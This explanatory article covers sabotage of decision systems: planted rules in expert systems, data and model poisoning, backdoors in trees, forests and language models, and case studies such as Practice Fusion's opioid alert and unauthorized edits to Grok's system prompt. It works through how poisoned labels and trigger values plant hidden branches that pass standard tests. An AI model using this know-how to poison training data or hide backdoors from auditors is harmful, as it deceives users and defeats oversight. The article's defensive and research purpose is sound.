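# Sabotage of AI systems through planted rules and poisoned training data

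## How rule-based and learned systems work, and where they can be tampered with

Sabotaging an AI system means deliberately altering what it uses to make decisions, so that it misbehaves to someone else's advantage. The saboteur may edit its rules, corrupt the examples it learns from, change the code that does the learning, or alter the finished product. For learned systems the usual word is *poisoning*, which NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, defines broadly as an attack during the training stage. Fooling a system with a misleading input, such as a doctored stop sign shown to a self-driving car, is different because it leaves the system's software intact. A sabotaged system has the fault wherever people use it.

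How well a saboteur can hide depends a good deal on the form in which the system stores its knowledge.

### Rules, trees and networks

An expert system is a program that makes decisions by applying if-then rules drawn from human expertise. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* divides such a program into two main parts: a knowledge base, which stores the rules and facts, and an inference engine, the general code that applies them. MYCIN, which a group at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections, grew to about 500 rules. One rule is that if an organism is gram-negative and rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence that it is a *Bacteroides*. This rule has a strength of 0.6 on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

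Van Melle explains in *The Structure of the MYCIN System* that MYCIN applies its rules backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, the program collects every rule whose conclusion concerns identity and checks the conditions one by one. If it lacks a fact, such as the organism's shape, it looks for other rules that would supply it, and if those fail, it prompts the physician. The physician can respond with the command WHY, and MYCIN prints the rule it is trying to apply.

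Van Melle considers it an advantage that a programmer can add, delete or modify single rules without drastically affecting the program's overall performance. A saboteur could exploit the same property by adding a rule that applies in one narrow situation and does not affect any other consultation. But such a planted rule (one added for a purpose hidden from users) would be written in plain words in the knowledge base, and MYCIN would print it for anyone who asked how it had reached the conclusion. Deleting a rule would probably be safer for the saboteur, because MYCIN explains a conclusion by listing the rules it successfully applied, and a deleted rule would not appear in that list.

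A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests ending in a decision. People can write one by hand, or a program can learn one from examples by choosing, at each step, the test that best separates the answers. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) uses a small tree that sorts cases described by two numbers. For the case (8, 6), the top test is whether the first number is at most 10. It is, so the case goes left, where the next test is whether the second number is at most 5. It is not, so the case ends at the answer −1. This path is easy to follow by hand. A random forest combines the votes of many trees, each trained on part of the data. A reader could in principle trace every tree in the same way, but most would find it too tedious.

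A neural network works from adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than written tests or rules. An invented network with two parameters shows how training sets them. It takes two inputs from an email, the number of links and whether the sender is a stranger (1 for yes, 0 for no). It multiplies each input by its parameter and adds the results to get a score, where 1 means spam and 0 means legitimate. If the parameters start at 0.2 and 0.1, an email with two links from a stranger scores 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. This training email is labeled "spam", so the score is 0.5 too low. Training then changes each parameter in proportion to the error and to the input it multiplies. With a step size of 0.1, the parameters become 0.3 and 0.15, and the same email scores 0.75.

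The procedure does not check whether a label is true, so if someone had changed the label to "legitimate", the same arithmetic would have moved the parameters to 0.1 and 0.05 and the score to 0.25.

Real networks pass the results of many such sums through further layers, repeat the adjustment over enormous numbers of examples, and have millions or billions of parameters. Each example shifts many parameters slightly, and each parameter affects how the network handles many different inputs. The most important difference for sabotage is that an auditor can read and delete a suspicious rule, whereas a behaviour planted in a network is spread across many parameters rather than stored in one place that can be read and removed.

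### Four points of entry

The knowledge base is the part that the fewest people can tamper with. For MYCIN, a medical program, an expert stated knowledge in English and a programmer converted it into code. The physicians who consulted the program did not help build it. The people who could plant a rule in such a system are the employees and contractors who build or maintain it and the experts who supply its knowledge. An outsider would have to break in or recruit one of them.

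Training data is far more exposed. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves, and it often requires no break-in because many systems learn from whatever the public sends them. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues assumed an organisation that regularly retrains its filter on the mail its staff receive, so anyone able to email the organisation can contribute a training example. Calzavara and colleagues describe one attacker who gives chosen products low ratings and another who opens a mailbox to report spam as legitimate. NIST warns that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of even the enormous public datasets used to train large models.

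Data suppliers and contractors who label data have more power than a member of the public because they can set the labels as well as the contents. In malware detection, for example, an outsider can submit files to a shared collection, but antivirus software or another external process labels them. Poisoning data without control over the labels is called *clean-label* poisoning.

The training code is a third place where an attacker can tamper with a learned system. Employees who run the training, contractors hired to run it, and maintainers of the open-source libraries it depends on could all do this. NIST mentions the random number generator as one component that an attacker might modify. An attacker who changes the code can leave the dataset unchanged, so even the most careful audit of the data would not detect the attack.

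The finished model is the last place where tampering can occur. An employee with access to the stored parameters can change them, and so can a company that distributes the model. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and alter its trained parameters, a stranger can also change them and upload the altered copy for others to use. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two situations that the literature often conflates: data poisoning, in which the victim uses their own procedure to train a model on bad data, and model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training and gives the victim the resulting model. Model poisoning requires a victim who is willing to use a stranger's model. This condition is easy to meet, since the review counted over 250 million combined downloads of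 the four most popular models on Hugging Face, a public repository.

### Three aims, and why testing tends to catch only one

Some attackers try to lower a system's overall accuracy. In the dictionary attack of Nelson and colleagues, the attacker sends emails that contain an entire English dictionary, 98,568 words in one version. The filter trains on these messages, correctly labeled as spam, and learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. It then sends legitimate mail to the spam folder. Nelson and colleagues judged that after 101 such emails were added to a training set of 10,000, most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter on. The spammer's goal is for users to turn it off and see all the spam.

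Other attackers want an error on one chosen case. The same researchers imagined a contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing competing bids. He sends the customer spam containing the names of his competitors' companies, products and employees, so the filter learns to treat the real bids as spam. They tested this on 20 target emails, adding 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000. An attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in each target changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets.

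The remaining aim is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a pattern in an image, a word, or a circumstance. NIST says backdoor attacks are the only kind in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later inputs, since the attacker has to train the system to respond to the trigger and then present it. The looser scheme in Fendley and colleagues allows an attacker to choose a trigger that turns up in inputs anyway, such as a particular person's name, and wait, which seems closer to what a patient saboteur would do.

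Developers ordinarily test a model on examples held back from training and count the correct answers. NIST says that such standard performance metrics usually reveal attacks that reduce accuracy generally. They are likely to miss an attack on a single chosen case, because that case is probably not in the test set. Even if it is, one error in a set of 10,000 lowers accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point. A backdoor need not lower the score at all, because ordinary test examples do not contain the trigger. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* that label flipping, which changes only the answers attached to training examples, degrades overall performance, while backdoors preserve performance on clean inputs.

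Testing can even work in the attacker's favour. If a developer takes the test examples from the same poisoned collection as the training examples, some test examples will carry the trigger and the attacker's false label, and the poisoned model's answers will be marked correct when they match that label.

Trial runs of an expert system can also miss a planted rule, because the rule does nothing until a case meets its conditions. But the system's owners can read the rules.

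### How to read the measurements

Experiments on poisoning usually report three numbers. The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the training data. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

Suppose researchers poison a model that recognises road signs by adding or altering 1% of its training images, and report 98% clean accuracy and 95% attack success. This means the model correctly names 980 of 1,000 ordinary signs and gives the attacker's chosen answer for 950 of 1,000 signs that bear the trigger. To judge how well the attack hides, a reader also needs to know the accuracy of a model trained on clean data. If that model scores 98.2%, few testers would suspect anything, but if it scores 99.9%, the poisoned model makes twenty times as many mistakes and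 testers might investigate. The 95% success rate is not the chance that a given sign on the road will be misread, because that depends on how often the trigger appears there.

The poisoning rate needs care because it depends on the unit counted. Nelson and colleagues point this out about their own headline figure. At 204 attack emails, or 2% of the messages, one version of the dictionary attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens (words or similar units of text) as the whole original training set, so the poison made up about 86% of the data when counted in tokens.

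Accuracy in the strict sense often does not apply to a model that writes text, because a question may have many acceptable answers. Fendley and colleagues therefore use the broader term "clean performance", with a measure suited to the task. The experimenter also has to define what counts as a successful attack, such as an output that contains an insult. Attack success rates on language models are comparable only if they use the same definition.

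### From malicious errors to neural backdoors

Researchers have studied malicious errors in training examples since the 1980s. In 1985 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant extended his mathematical model of learning to cover errors in the examples, including worst-case errors. Later that decade, Kearns and Li proved limits on the rate of such errors that any learning program can tolerate, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. In their model, each example has a fixed probability of being replaced by an adversary, who can choose any replacement, has unlimited computing power and knows the learner's internal state. They had accidental errors in mind, such as those from an "occasionally faulty teacher" in a training session for an expert system or from unreliable communication equipment, but they assumed malice so that their results would hold whatever form the errors took. Theorists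 still work on the model, as *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) shows.

Researchers attacked working security software about twenty years after Valiant's work. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers fed fake network traffic to a program that generates signatures for detecting computer worms. The attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Both attacks exploited software that learns from material strangers send, and both aimed to make that software useless.

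Backdoors in neural networks date from 2017, when the BadNets experiment trained image classifiers to respond to a small patch added to a picture. Later researchers developed triggers that are harder for a human inspector to spot and extended backdoors to text, where a word, a sentence or a writing style can serve as the trigger.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A documented case of sabotage shows that someone did it, what kind of access they had, and what they stood to gain. Documented cases don't show how common sabotage is, because they include only the sabotage that was discovered, and a well-made backdoor is designed to stay hidden.

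An experiment shows what is possible under its assumptions, and some assumptions give the attacker more power than others. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, which studies an older type of learned classifier, assumes that the attacker knows the victim's training data. It calls this "generally, an unrealistic assumption" but defends it as a way to study the worst case. Nelson and colleagues restricted their attacker, who could not write the email headers freely and whose messages were always labelled as spam when the filter trained on them. An attack that succeeds under such restrictions is more worrying than one that requires knowing the training data. Tests of defences also depend on their assumptions, since a detector that catches the attacks its designers tried may miss one built to evade it.

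A proof holds in every situation that fits its definitions, including untested ones. The adversary in Kearns and Li is stronger than any real saboteur, so a learner that provably withstands it at some error rate also withstands real saboteurs at that rate, if the theorem's other conditions hold. Impossibility results are harder to apply to real attacks. A proof that no learner can tolerate more than a certain rate of errors means that some adversary could defeat any given learner in some situation, but a real attacker may lack the knowledge and computing power to do so. NIST reports that no security proofs of the strongest kind exist for widely used learning algorithms, and developers adopt most defences because they appear to work in practice.

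## Documented cases of rules planted in decision software

### The pain alert in Practice Fusion's record system

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for keeping patients' records. Drug companies paid it to build alerts into the software. Each alert worked like a small expert system, comparing the facts in a patient's record with written conditions. If the record met them, a message advised the doctor to consider certain information, tests or paperwork. In January 2020 the company admitted taking kickbacks for an alert meant to increase prescriptions of opioid painkillers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*.

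Most of the detail comes from two court papers. Practice Fusion agreed that everything in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) is true. The formal charge, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), covers the same events but adds claims made only by the government. Both papers call the opioid maker "Pharma Co. X". The Vermont newspaper Seven Days used court documents to identify it as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. Purdue pleaded guilty in November 2020 to conspiring with Practice Fusion, as the U.S. Department of Justice reported in *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*.

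Purdue and Practice Fusion began talking in 2013. One early idea was to screen patients for a history of substance abuse before long-term opioid treatment, which might have made prescribing safer, but the companies did not pursue it. By March 2015 Purdue was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses, and Practice Fusion offered software that could "influence provider behavior". Its pitch targeted patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids. Immediate-release opioids were less dangerous than extended-release ones, which release the drug over many hours or days, but they were less profitable for Purdue.

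A Practice Fusion sales executive estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in revenue. He told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to the client instead. Purdue paid $959,700. Under the contract, the project was to follow national evidence-based guidelines and not encourage the use of any particular Purdue product. Notes from the first design call defined success as increased prescriptions for Purdue's drugs, with the word "appropriately" in capitals.

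The alert went live on 6 July 2016 and had three parts. The first encouraged the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10. The second suggested a questionnaire about how bad the pain was and how it affected the patient, if the patient had two or more scores of at least 4 in the previous three months or a diagnosis of chronic pain. The third called for a follow-up plan if the patient had reported a score of 4 or more twice within four months, or had both chronic pain and a completed questionnaire. The doctor filled in the plan from an alphabetical menu of ten options that included opioid therapy, with "extended release" in brackets.

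A hypothetical patient who has never taken an opioid reports pain of 4 out of 10 for a sprained ankle in May and 4 out of 10 for a toothache in July. Those two scores trigger the third alert, and its menu presents extended-release opioids and physical therapy to her doctor as equal options.

Accepted medical practice was very different. In March 2016, while the companies were still designing the alert, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. It advised doctors to prefer other treatments and, if they did prescribe opioids, to start with immediate-release ones. Doctors should consider extended-release opioids only for severe, continuous pain in patients who had taken immediate-release opioids daily for at least a week. People building the alert read the guideline but did not incorporate its recommendations.

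They took most of the menu from an article on opioid abuse in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which carried a warning that it was not intended as clinical instruction for treating chronic pain. They added opioids to the article's list of treatments and left out its precautions, such as screening for addiction and urine tests. The official quality measure attached to the contract also requires a plan whenever a pain assessment is positive, but the alert appeared only for chronic pain or repeated scores.

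Practice Fusion's clinical staff drafted the alert. Purdue's director of e-marketing and the Practice Fusion sales executive then proposed edits that would make it more likely to raise prescriptions. In January 2016 the Purdue director asked for a box in which doctors could record that they had started an extended-release opioid, hoping it would prompt them to reconsider the patient's treatment. Days later the sales executive, who was not a physician, sent back a draft that listed extended-release opioids as a treatment. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who lacked experience treating pain, approved the change. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's charge, Purdue's marketers also helped choose the questionnaire and define chronic pain, and the e-marketing director had to approve the alert's logic.

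By the end of November 2016, the alert had appeared during 21 million visits, involving 7.5 million patients and 97,000 healthcare providers. By the time Practice Fusion removed it in spring 2019, it had appeared more than 230 million times. The company admitted that providers who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not.

In its charge, the government attributes tens of thousands of additional prescriptions to the alerts. That estimate holds only if the two groups of providers were otherwise alike. Doctors who see many patients in pain would trigger more alerts, and they would also write more opioid prescriptions with or without the software, so the alerts may not explain all of the difference.

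Practice Fusion's programmers could read every condition in the rule, and doctors could see the messages and the menu, but the rule's purpose was hidden. The company presented the alerts to physicians as objective medical guidance, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty To Obstructing Government Investigations*. The case shows that a planted rule can stay in use for almost three years even when tens of thousands of trained professionals see its advice and are free to ignore it. Because the vendor itself authorised the rule, the case doesn't show that an intruder or a rogue employee could have added one without the vendor noticing.

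Prosecutors found the alert through a series of investigations that began with a malpractice case, according to Seven Days. In 2014 a widower in Vermont sued his late wife's doctor for failing to order a brain scan. The electronic record showed that the doctor had ordered one, so the government lawyer defending the clinic began to investigate eClinicalWorks, which supplied the clinic's record software. That inquiry ended in a civil settlement, and the investigators used what they had learned to look at other vendors, including Practice Fusion. A civil fraud investigation of Practice Fusion then led to the criminal charges. Practice Fusion and Purdue had nothing to do with the woman's death.

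Practice Fusion failed to disclose the scheme even after prosecutors demanded documents about Purdue, and it told them several times that it had found nothing troubling, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020). Under such an agreement, prosecutors file a charge but later drop it if the company keeps to the terms. Practice Fusion began to cooperate only in 2019, when prosecutors said they were ready to charge it. It then promptly removed every alert that a drug company had paid for.

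The $145 million that Practice Fusion agreed to pay covers more than this one alert, so it is a poor measure of the harm the alert caused. The total consists of a criminal fine of $25.4 million, the $959,700 that Purdue had paid, and $118.6 million to settle civil claims. The civil claims also concern thirteen other sponsored alerts and false statements that Practice Fusion allegedly made to get its software certified. No court ruled on those allegations.

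### Volkswagen's rule for emissions tests

The engine-control software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which contained no AI, had a planted rule triggered by official emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, the software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. These readings reveal a test because a car on a test stand runs through a published sequence of speeds while nobody steers.

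Software in some Volkswagen diesel cars kept pollution within the legal limit during emissions tests. On the road it switched to other settings, and the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The US Environmental Protection Agency counted about 482,000 such cars in the United States.

Volkswagen's software cut the cars' emissions during the official test and let them pollute the rest of the time. This is the reverse of most backdoors, where the trigger sets off the bad behaviour. Repeating the test would never have exposed the rule, because every repetition supplied the trigger. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three US felonies, including conspiracy to defraud the United States. As at Practice Fusion, the company wrote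 the rule itself and deceived outsiders, in this case regulators and buyers.

### Instructions added to Grok

A company can change a language model's behaviour without retraining it by editing the system prompt, the instructions that precede each conversation. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said on X that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it bypassed the company's review of prompt changes.

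A similar incident had occurred in February, when users who asked Grok to show its prompt found an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, wrote on X that an employee had added the line without asking for approval, and the company removed it.

If xAI's account is right, insiders planted these instructions against their employer's policy, unlike in the Practice Fusion and Volkswagen cases. The evidence is weaker, however, because Practice Fusion and Volkswagen admitted facts to prosecutors, while the claim that nobody in charge at xAI approved the changes comes from the company itself, which has an obvious reason to blame an individual.

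People noticed the May instruction within hours because it affected replies to all sorts of posts. Far fewer people would have had a chance to notice one that applied only to questions about, say, a single company's products.

### Why a planted rule passes the classical checks

Builders of expert systems had methods for checking a knowledge base long before any of these cases. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a program that checked the rules of ONCOCIN, a Stanford system that advised on cancer chemotherapy. The program grouped the rules that draw conclusions about the same thing, such as the dose of a drug, and made a table with a row for every combination of their conditions. A combination that no rule covers is a gap. Two rules that apply to the same combination conflict if their conclusions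 differ, and one is redundant if their conclusions agree.

Suppose a set of dosing rules depends on whether a patient's white blood cell count is low and whether she has had radiotherapy, which gives a table of four rows. If one rule for a low count after radiotherapy gives a half dose and another gives three-quarters, the program reports a conflict. But if only one rule covers that row and a saboteur changes its dose from half to full, every row still has exactly one answer. The program reports nothing, although the full dose could kill the patient.

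These checks do hinder a careless saboteur, who creates a conflict by adding a second rule where one already exists. A redundancy check can also catch a subtler attack, in which the saboteur copies an existing rule in a system such as MYCIN that combines the evidence from separate rules. If two rules with strengths *x* and *y* support the same conclusion, MYCIN gives it a combined strength of *x* + *y*(1 − *x*). Copying the *Bacteroides* rule described earlier, which has a strength of 0.6, makes the program count the same evidence twice and raises the strength of the conclusion to 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84.

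In *Knowledge Base Verification*, Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1987) later added tests for rules that depend on one another in a circle, conditions that nothing can satisfy and conclusions that don't affect the outcome. A planted rule is useless to a saboteur unless it is reachable and affects the outcome, so a competently written one passes these tests too.

Practice Fusion's alert would probably have passed almost every check. Its conditions are clear, and its three parts do not contradict one another. A completeness check might have reported that a patient with a single score of 4 and no chronic pain gets no follow-up plan, but closing that gap would have extended the treatment menu to even more patients. A consistency checker would have found the conflict with the CDC guideline only if someone had already entered the guideline into the knowledge base as rules. The checker compares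 rules with one another and has no information about medicine or about who profits from a rule.

### Checks that would catch one

A reviewer therefore needs something outside the knowledge base to compare a rule with, most obviously a recorded medical or technical source for each rule. Practice Fusion's alert had sources of a kind, the journal article and the quality measure, so requiring a citation would not have stopped it. A reviewer who read those sources might have. The article was not meant for this use, and its list of treatments did not include opioids. The alert's threshold did not come from the quality measure.

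The reviewer also has to be independent. According to the government's charge, physicians at both companies approved the alert although they had read the CDC guideline. In December 2016 a Purdue lawyer objected that the alert had not received proper legal review and considered pausing it. The sales executive who had helped design the alert gathered the material for the belated review, and that material did not explain the alert's commercial purpose.

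The settlement required an outside organisation to approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion could use it. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Oversight Organization Mandate Addendum* (2020), that organisation had to hire medical experts with no financial connection to the sponsor, who would check that each alert was medically appropriate and commercially neutral.

Practice Fusion's first oversight organisation resigned. Prosecutors alleged that the company had not given it adequate access to information and witnesses and had failed to replace it. The company denied breaking the agreement but paid a $200,000 fine and accepted an eleven-week extension, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* (2022).

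A version history records who changed which rule, when, and ideally at whose request. It is the natural defence against someone deleting a rule, which MYCIN's explanations would not reveal. At Practice Fusion, a history that included reasons would have shown that the extended-release option was added to the alert because a drug company's marketers asked for it.

The history has to be kept where insiders cannot erase it, since the former sales executive in the U.S. Department of Justice case admitted deleting hundreds of relevant files from his laptop. The department's *Additional Compliance Terms* (2020) required Practice Fusion to keep every version of its code used for government testing or certification. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could follow each change, and promised further checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without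 review.

None of these records would restrain a company that plants the rule itself and keeps the history secret. Monitoring decisions can still work if outsiders can do it, as researchers did when they drove Volkswagen's cars on the road. Monitoring means comparing decisions before and after a change, preferably while withholding the change from a randomly chosen control group of users.

Practice Fusion did much of this monitoring for its client, Purdue. In a December 2016 presentation, it reported "a general shift" from immediate-release to extended-release opioids since the alert had begun. The presentation also showed that extended-release opioids had done worst of the treatments compared, with pain falling in only 39% of the patients who took them. A safety reviewer would have treated these two findings together as a reason to withdraw the alert, but the companies kept it running.

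They later presented a poster at a public symposium that gave a different impression, reporting that the share of care plans mentioning opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. But the U.S. Department of Justice points out that the poster did not analyse actual opioid prescriptions. Monitoring a rule requires measuring the decision its sponsor would profit from, which here was the prescription.

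Monitoring averages works best for detecting a rule that applies often. The pain alert appeared hundreds of millions of times, so even a small effect on each doctor could add up to a visible shift. A planted rule in a loan program that changed one decision in 10,000 would barely move the approval rate, so someone would have to find it by reading the rules.

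## Experiments on decision trees and random forests

A program works out the rules of a learned decision tree from examples, so a saboteur can supply examples that lead the program to create a particular rule, without editing the tree directly.

### How a tree learns

The program starts with all the training examples in one group. To find the test that best separates the answers, it measures how mixed a group is by its *entropy*. If a share *p* of the group has a positive answer, the entropy is

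−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

A group's entropy is 0 when every case has the same answer and 1 when the answers split evenly. The *information gain* of a test is the entropy of the group before the split minus the average entropy of the two groups after it, weighted by their sizes. The program calculates the gain of every available test and keeps the test with the highest gain. It then repeats this inside each new group until no test has a positive gain or the tree reaches a limit set by the developer, such as a maximum depth. The final groups are the tree's leaves, and each leaf gives the answer that most of its training examples have.

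Calzavara and colleagues work through a case with 11 examples, 6 positive and 5 negative, which have an entropy of 0.99. One test puts 4 positives and 1 negative on the left and 2 positives and 4 negatives on the right. The left group has an entropy of 0.72 and the right group 0.92. Their weighted average is 5/11 × 0.72 + 6/11 × 0.92 = 0.83, so the gain is about 0.16.

Now an attacker changes the label of one positive example in the left group to negative. The group now has 3 positives and 2 negatives, and its entropy rises to 0.97. The entropy of the whole set stays at 0.99, because the set goes from 6 positives and 5 negatives to 5 positives and 6 negatives. The gain of the test drops to about 0.05.

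Suppose a rival test divides the original 11 examples into a group of 4 positives and 2 negatives and a group of 2 positives and 3 negatives. Its gain is only 0.05, so the program does not choose it. But if the relabelled example is in the second group, that group now has 1 positive and 4 negatives, and the rival's gain rises to 0.16. One false label has reversed the ranking, so the program will choose the rival test and build the tree below this point from the groups it produces.

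The attacker has to choose carefully which label to flip. Flipping the one negative example on the left would have made that group entirely positive and raised the original test's gain to 0.44.

### Choosing which labels to flip

With thousands of examples, flipping one label rarely changes the first test in the tree and is more likely to change a test lower down, where the groups are small. An attacker who can flip many labels therefore wants the combination that does the most damage, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 labels out of 1,000, which is too many to try.

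A greedy attacker flips one label at a time. He trains a new tree for each label he could flip, keeps the flip that lowers accuracy the most, and repeats. With 5,000 examples and 500 flips, this can mean training 2.5 million trees. Timber, the attack that Calzavara and colleagues designed, reaches the same result faster by retraining only part of each tree. For every test in the tree, it first computes which flips would leave that test as the best choice. To evaluate a flip, it then follows the example down the tree to the first test the flip could change, and retrains the tree from there down. In their illustration, a flip in a training set of 1,000 requires retraining a branch with 400 examples. On the largest of their datasets, the plain greedy attack had not finished after ten hours, while Timber took 1 hour 41 minutes.

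They ran Timber against random forests of up to 15 trees on four public datasets about molecules (Musk2), wines, emails (Spambase) and breast tumours. They let the attacker flip up to 10% of the training labels, always from positive to negative, and consider 10% the upper limit of a realistic attack. The main measure of damage was the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect model and combines the share of real positives that the model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right.

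| Dataset | F1, clean data | F1 after Timber | With nearest-neighbour cleaning | With bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

On Musk2 the damage looks much smaller when measured by accuracy, which fell from 0.96 to 0.88. Only 15% of the molecules are positive, so a model that always predicted "negative" would be 85% accurate.

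Because of the same imbalance, flipping 10% of labels was a stronger attack than it sounds. Every flip hit a positive example, so the attacker relabelled about two thirds of the positives in Musk2, 40% of those in the wine data and roughly a quarter in the other two sets. The losses in F1 follow these shares fairly closely: 0.49 for Musk2, 0.40 for the wine data, and 0.22 and 0.25 for the other two. In practice, an attacker would find it hard to control that much of a rare class unless he did the labelling himself.

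Timber's attacker also knows the training data, the learning program and all its settings, but this knowledge matters less than the ability to change so many labels. A simpler attack, which uses an entropy score to pick which labels to change and requires no knowledge of the training process, cut the F1 score on Musk2 to 0.49, compared with 0.39 for Timber.

The two defences work quite differently. Nearest-neighbour cleaning compares each training example with the examples most similar to it and, if enough of them agree on a label, gives it that label. With eight neighbours and a threshold of 75%, an email marked "legitimate" becomes "spam" if seven of its neighbours are spam. Bagging trains many models on small subsets of the data and lets them vote, so that each false label reaches only some of the voters. (Some forms of bagging also come with a robustness certificate, a proof that a limited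 number of poisoned examples cannot change a prediction.)

Both defences recovered some of the loss, but neither recovered half of it on Musk2. Nearest-neighbour cleaning probably did badly there because so many of the neighbours of a relabelled positive example also had false labels. Bagging recovered the full loss on the breast cancer data, but that problem is so easy that a tree with a single test scores 0.95. These results overstate how well the defences work, since Calzavara and colleagues chose the settings that scored best on validation data.

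### A backdoor in a loan tree

Planting a backdoor takes a different sort of poison from flipped labels, as a small invented example can show.

A lender has 1,000 past cases. It approved all 600 applicants with high incomes and refused all 400 with low incomes. A program trained on these cases builds a tree with only one test, on income, because that test separates all the approvals from all the refusals.

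An attacker now adds ten low-income cases, about 1% of the data, that carry a reference code no real application has, and marks them "approved". Income still has the highest gain, 0.90 compared with 0.007 for the code, so the first test stays the same. But the low-income group now holds 400 refusals and 10 approvals, which gives it an entropy of about 0.165. A test for the code removes all of that entropy, so the program adds the test. The finished tree approves high-income applicants and refuses low-income applicants unless they enter the code.

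Real applications never contain the code, so the tree gives them the same answers as before, and clean accuracy does not change. Anyone who draws this tree can see the extra branch, but nobody is likely to look for one in a forest of 200 trees with thousands of branches each.

The developer can block the branch by requiring every leaf to hold at least 20 training examples. The leaf for the code would hold only ten, so the program can't create it, and all 410 low-income cases stay in one leaf that refuses everyone.

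A minimum leaf size also removes legitimate exceptions. Suppose that eight of the original low-income applicants got their loans because a relative guaranteed the debt. Eight cases are also too few for a leaf, so the tree would refuse similar applicants, and accuracy on cases like the lender's would fall by 0.8 percentage points. The attacker can get past the limit by adding only ten more fake cases. A minimum leaf size is therefore useful mainly when the attacker can contribute very few examples and the lender has few rare exceptions that matter.

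### Random forests: stable under random flips, open to backdoors

A random forest should be somewhat harder to attack, because each tree trains on only part of the data and input columns, and the attacker needs a majority of the trees to learn the hidden branch. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) tested how much protection this gives. They trained a forest of 100 trees and two simpler classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test collection, and poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the images.

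In one set of runs, randomly chosen images were given random wrong labels. Poisoning 20% of the data this way cut the accuracy of logistic regression, which classifies by adding up weighted inputs, from 90% to 83%. The random forest's accuracy fell only from 94.75% to 94%.

In the other runs, they stamped a small white square in the corner of each poisoned image and labelled it "0". The forest then classified every stamped test image as 0 at all three poisoning rates. Its accuracy on clean images stayed between 94.25% and 94.8%. At the 5% rate, it classified one more of the 2,000 clean test images correctly than the unpoisoned forest did. On a harder collection of clothing images, the attack success rate was at least 99.2%.

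The most accurate of the three classifiers was also the easiest to backdoor on the digits. This is probably because random false labels contradict one another, so the trees make different mistakes and outvote each other's, while the stamped images all reinforce the same association. Digits rarely reach the corner of the picture, so the white square works much like the loan code.

A forest that withstands random label flips may still be vulnerable to flips chosen by an attacker. Random flipping had so little effect in the tests by Calzavara and colleagues that they left it out of their comparison, yet the flips selected by Timber severely degraded a forest trained on Musk2. The backdoor result also has limits. Even at the lowest poisoning rate, the attacker controlled 400 of the 8,000 training images. The square was easy to see, and Khan and Abusaqer tested no defences.

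### Triggers made of ordinary values

A reference code that no real case has would stand out to anyone who listed the values in that column. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) presents a trigger for tabular data that uses only values already found in each column, making small shifts in many columns at once.

An attacker can easily shift a number, but a column such as "type of employment" holds words, so CatBack turns each word into a number according to how often it occurs. A word that appears *c* times becomes (*m* − *c*)/(*m* − 1), where *m* is the count for the most common word in the column. With 500 salaried applicants and 100 self-employed ones, "salaried" becomes 0 and "self-employed" becomes 400/499, or about 0.8. The attacker can then search for shifts that push cases towards the answer he wants. He keeps each result within the column's existing range and turns the numbers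 back into words before handing over the data.
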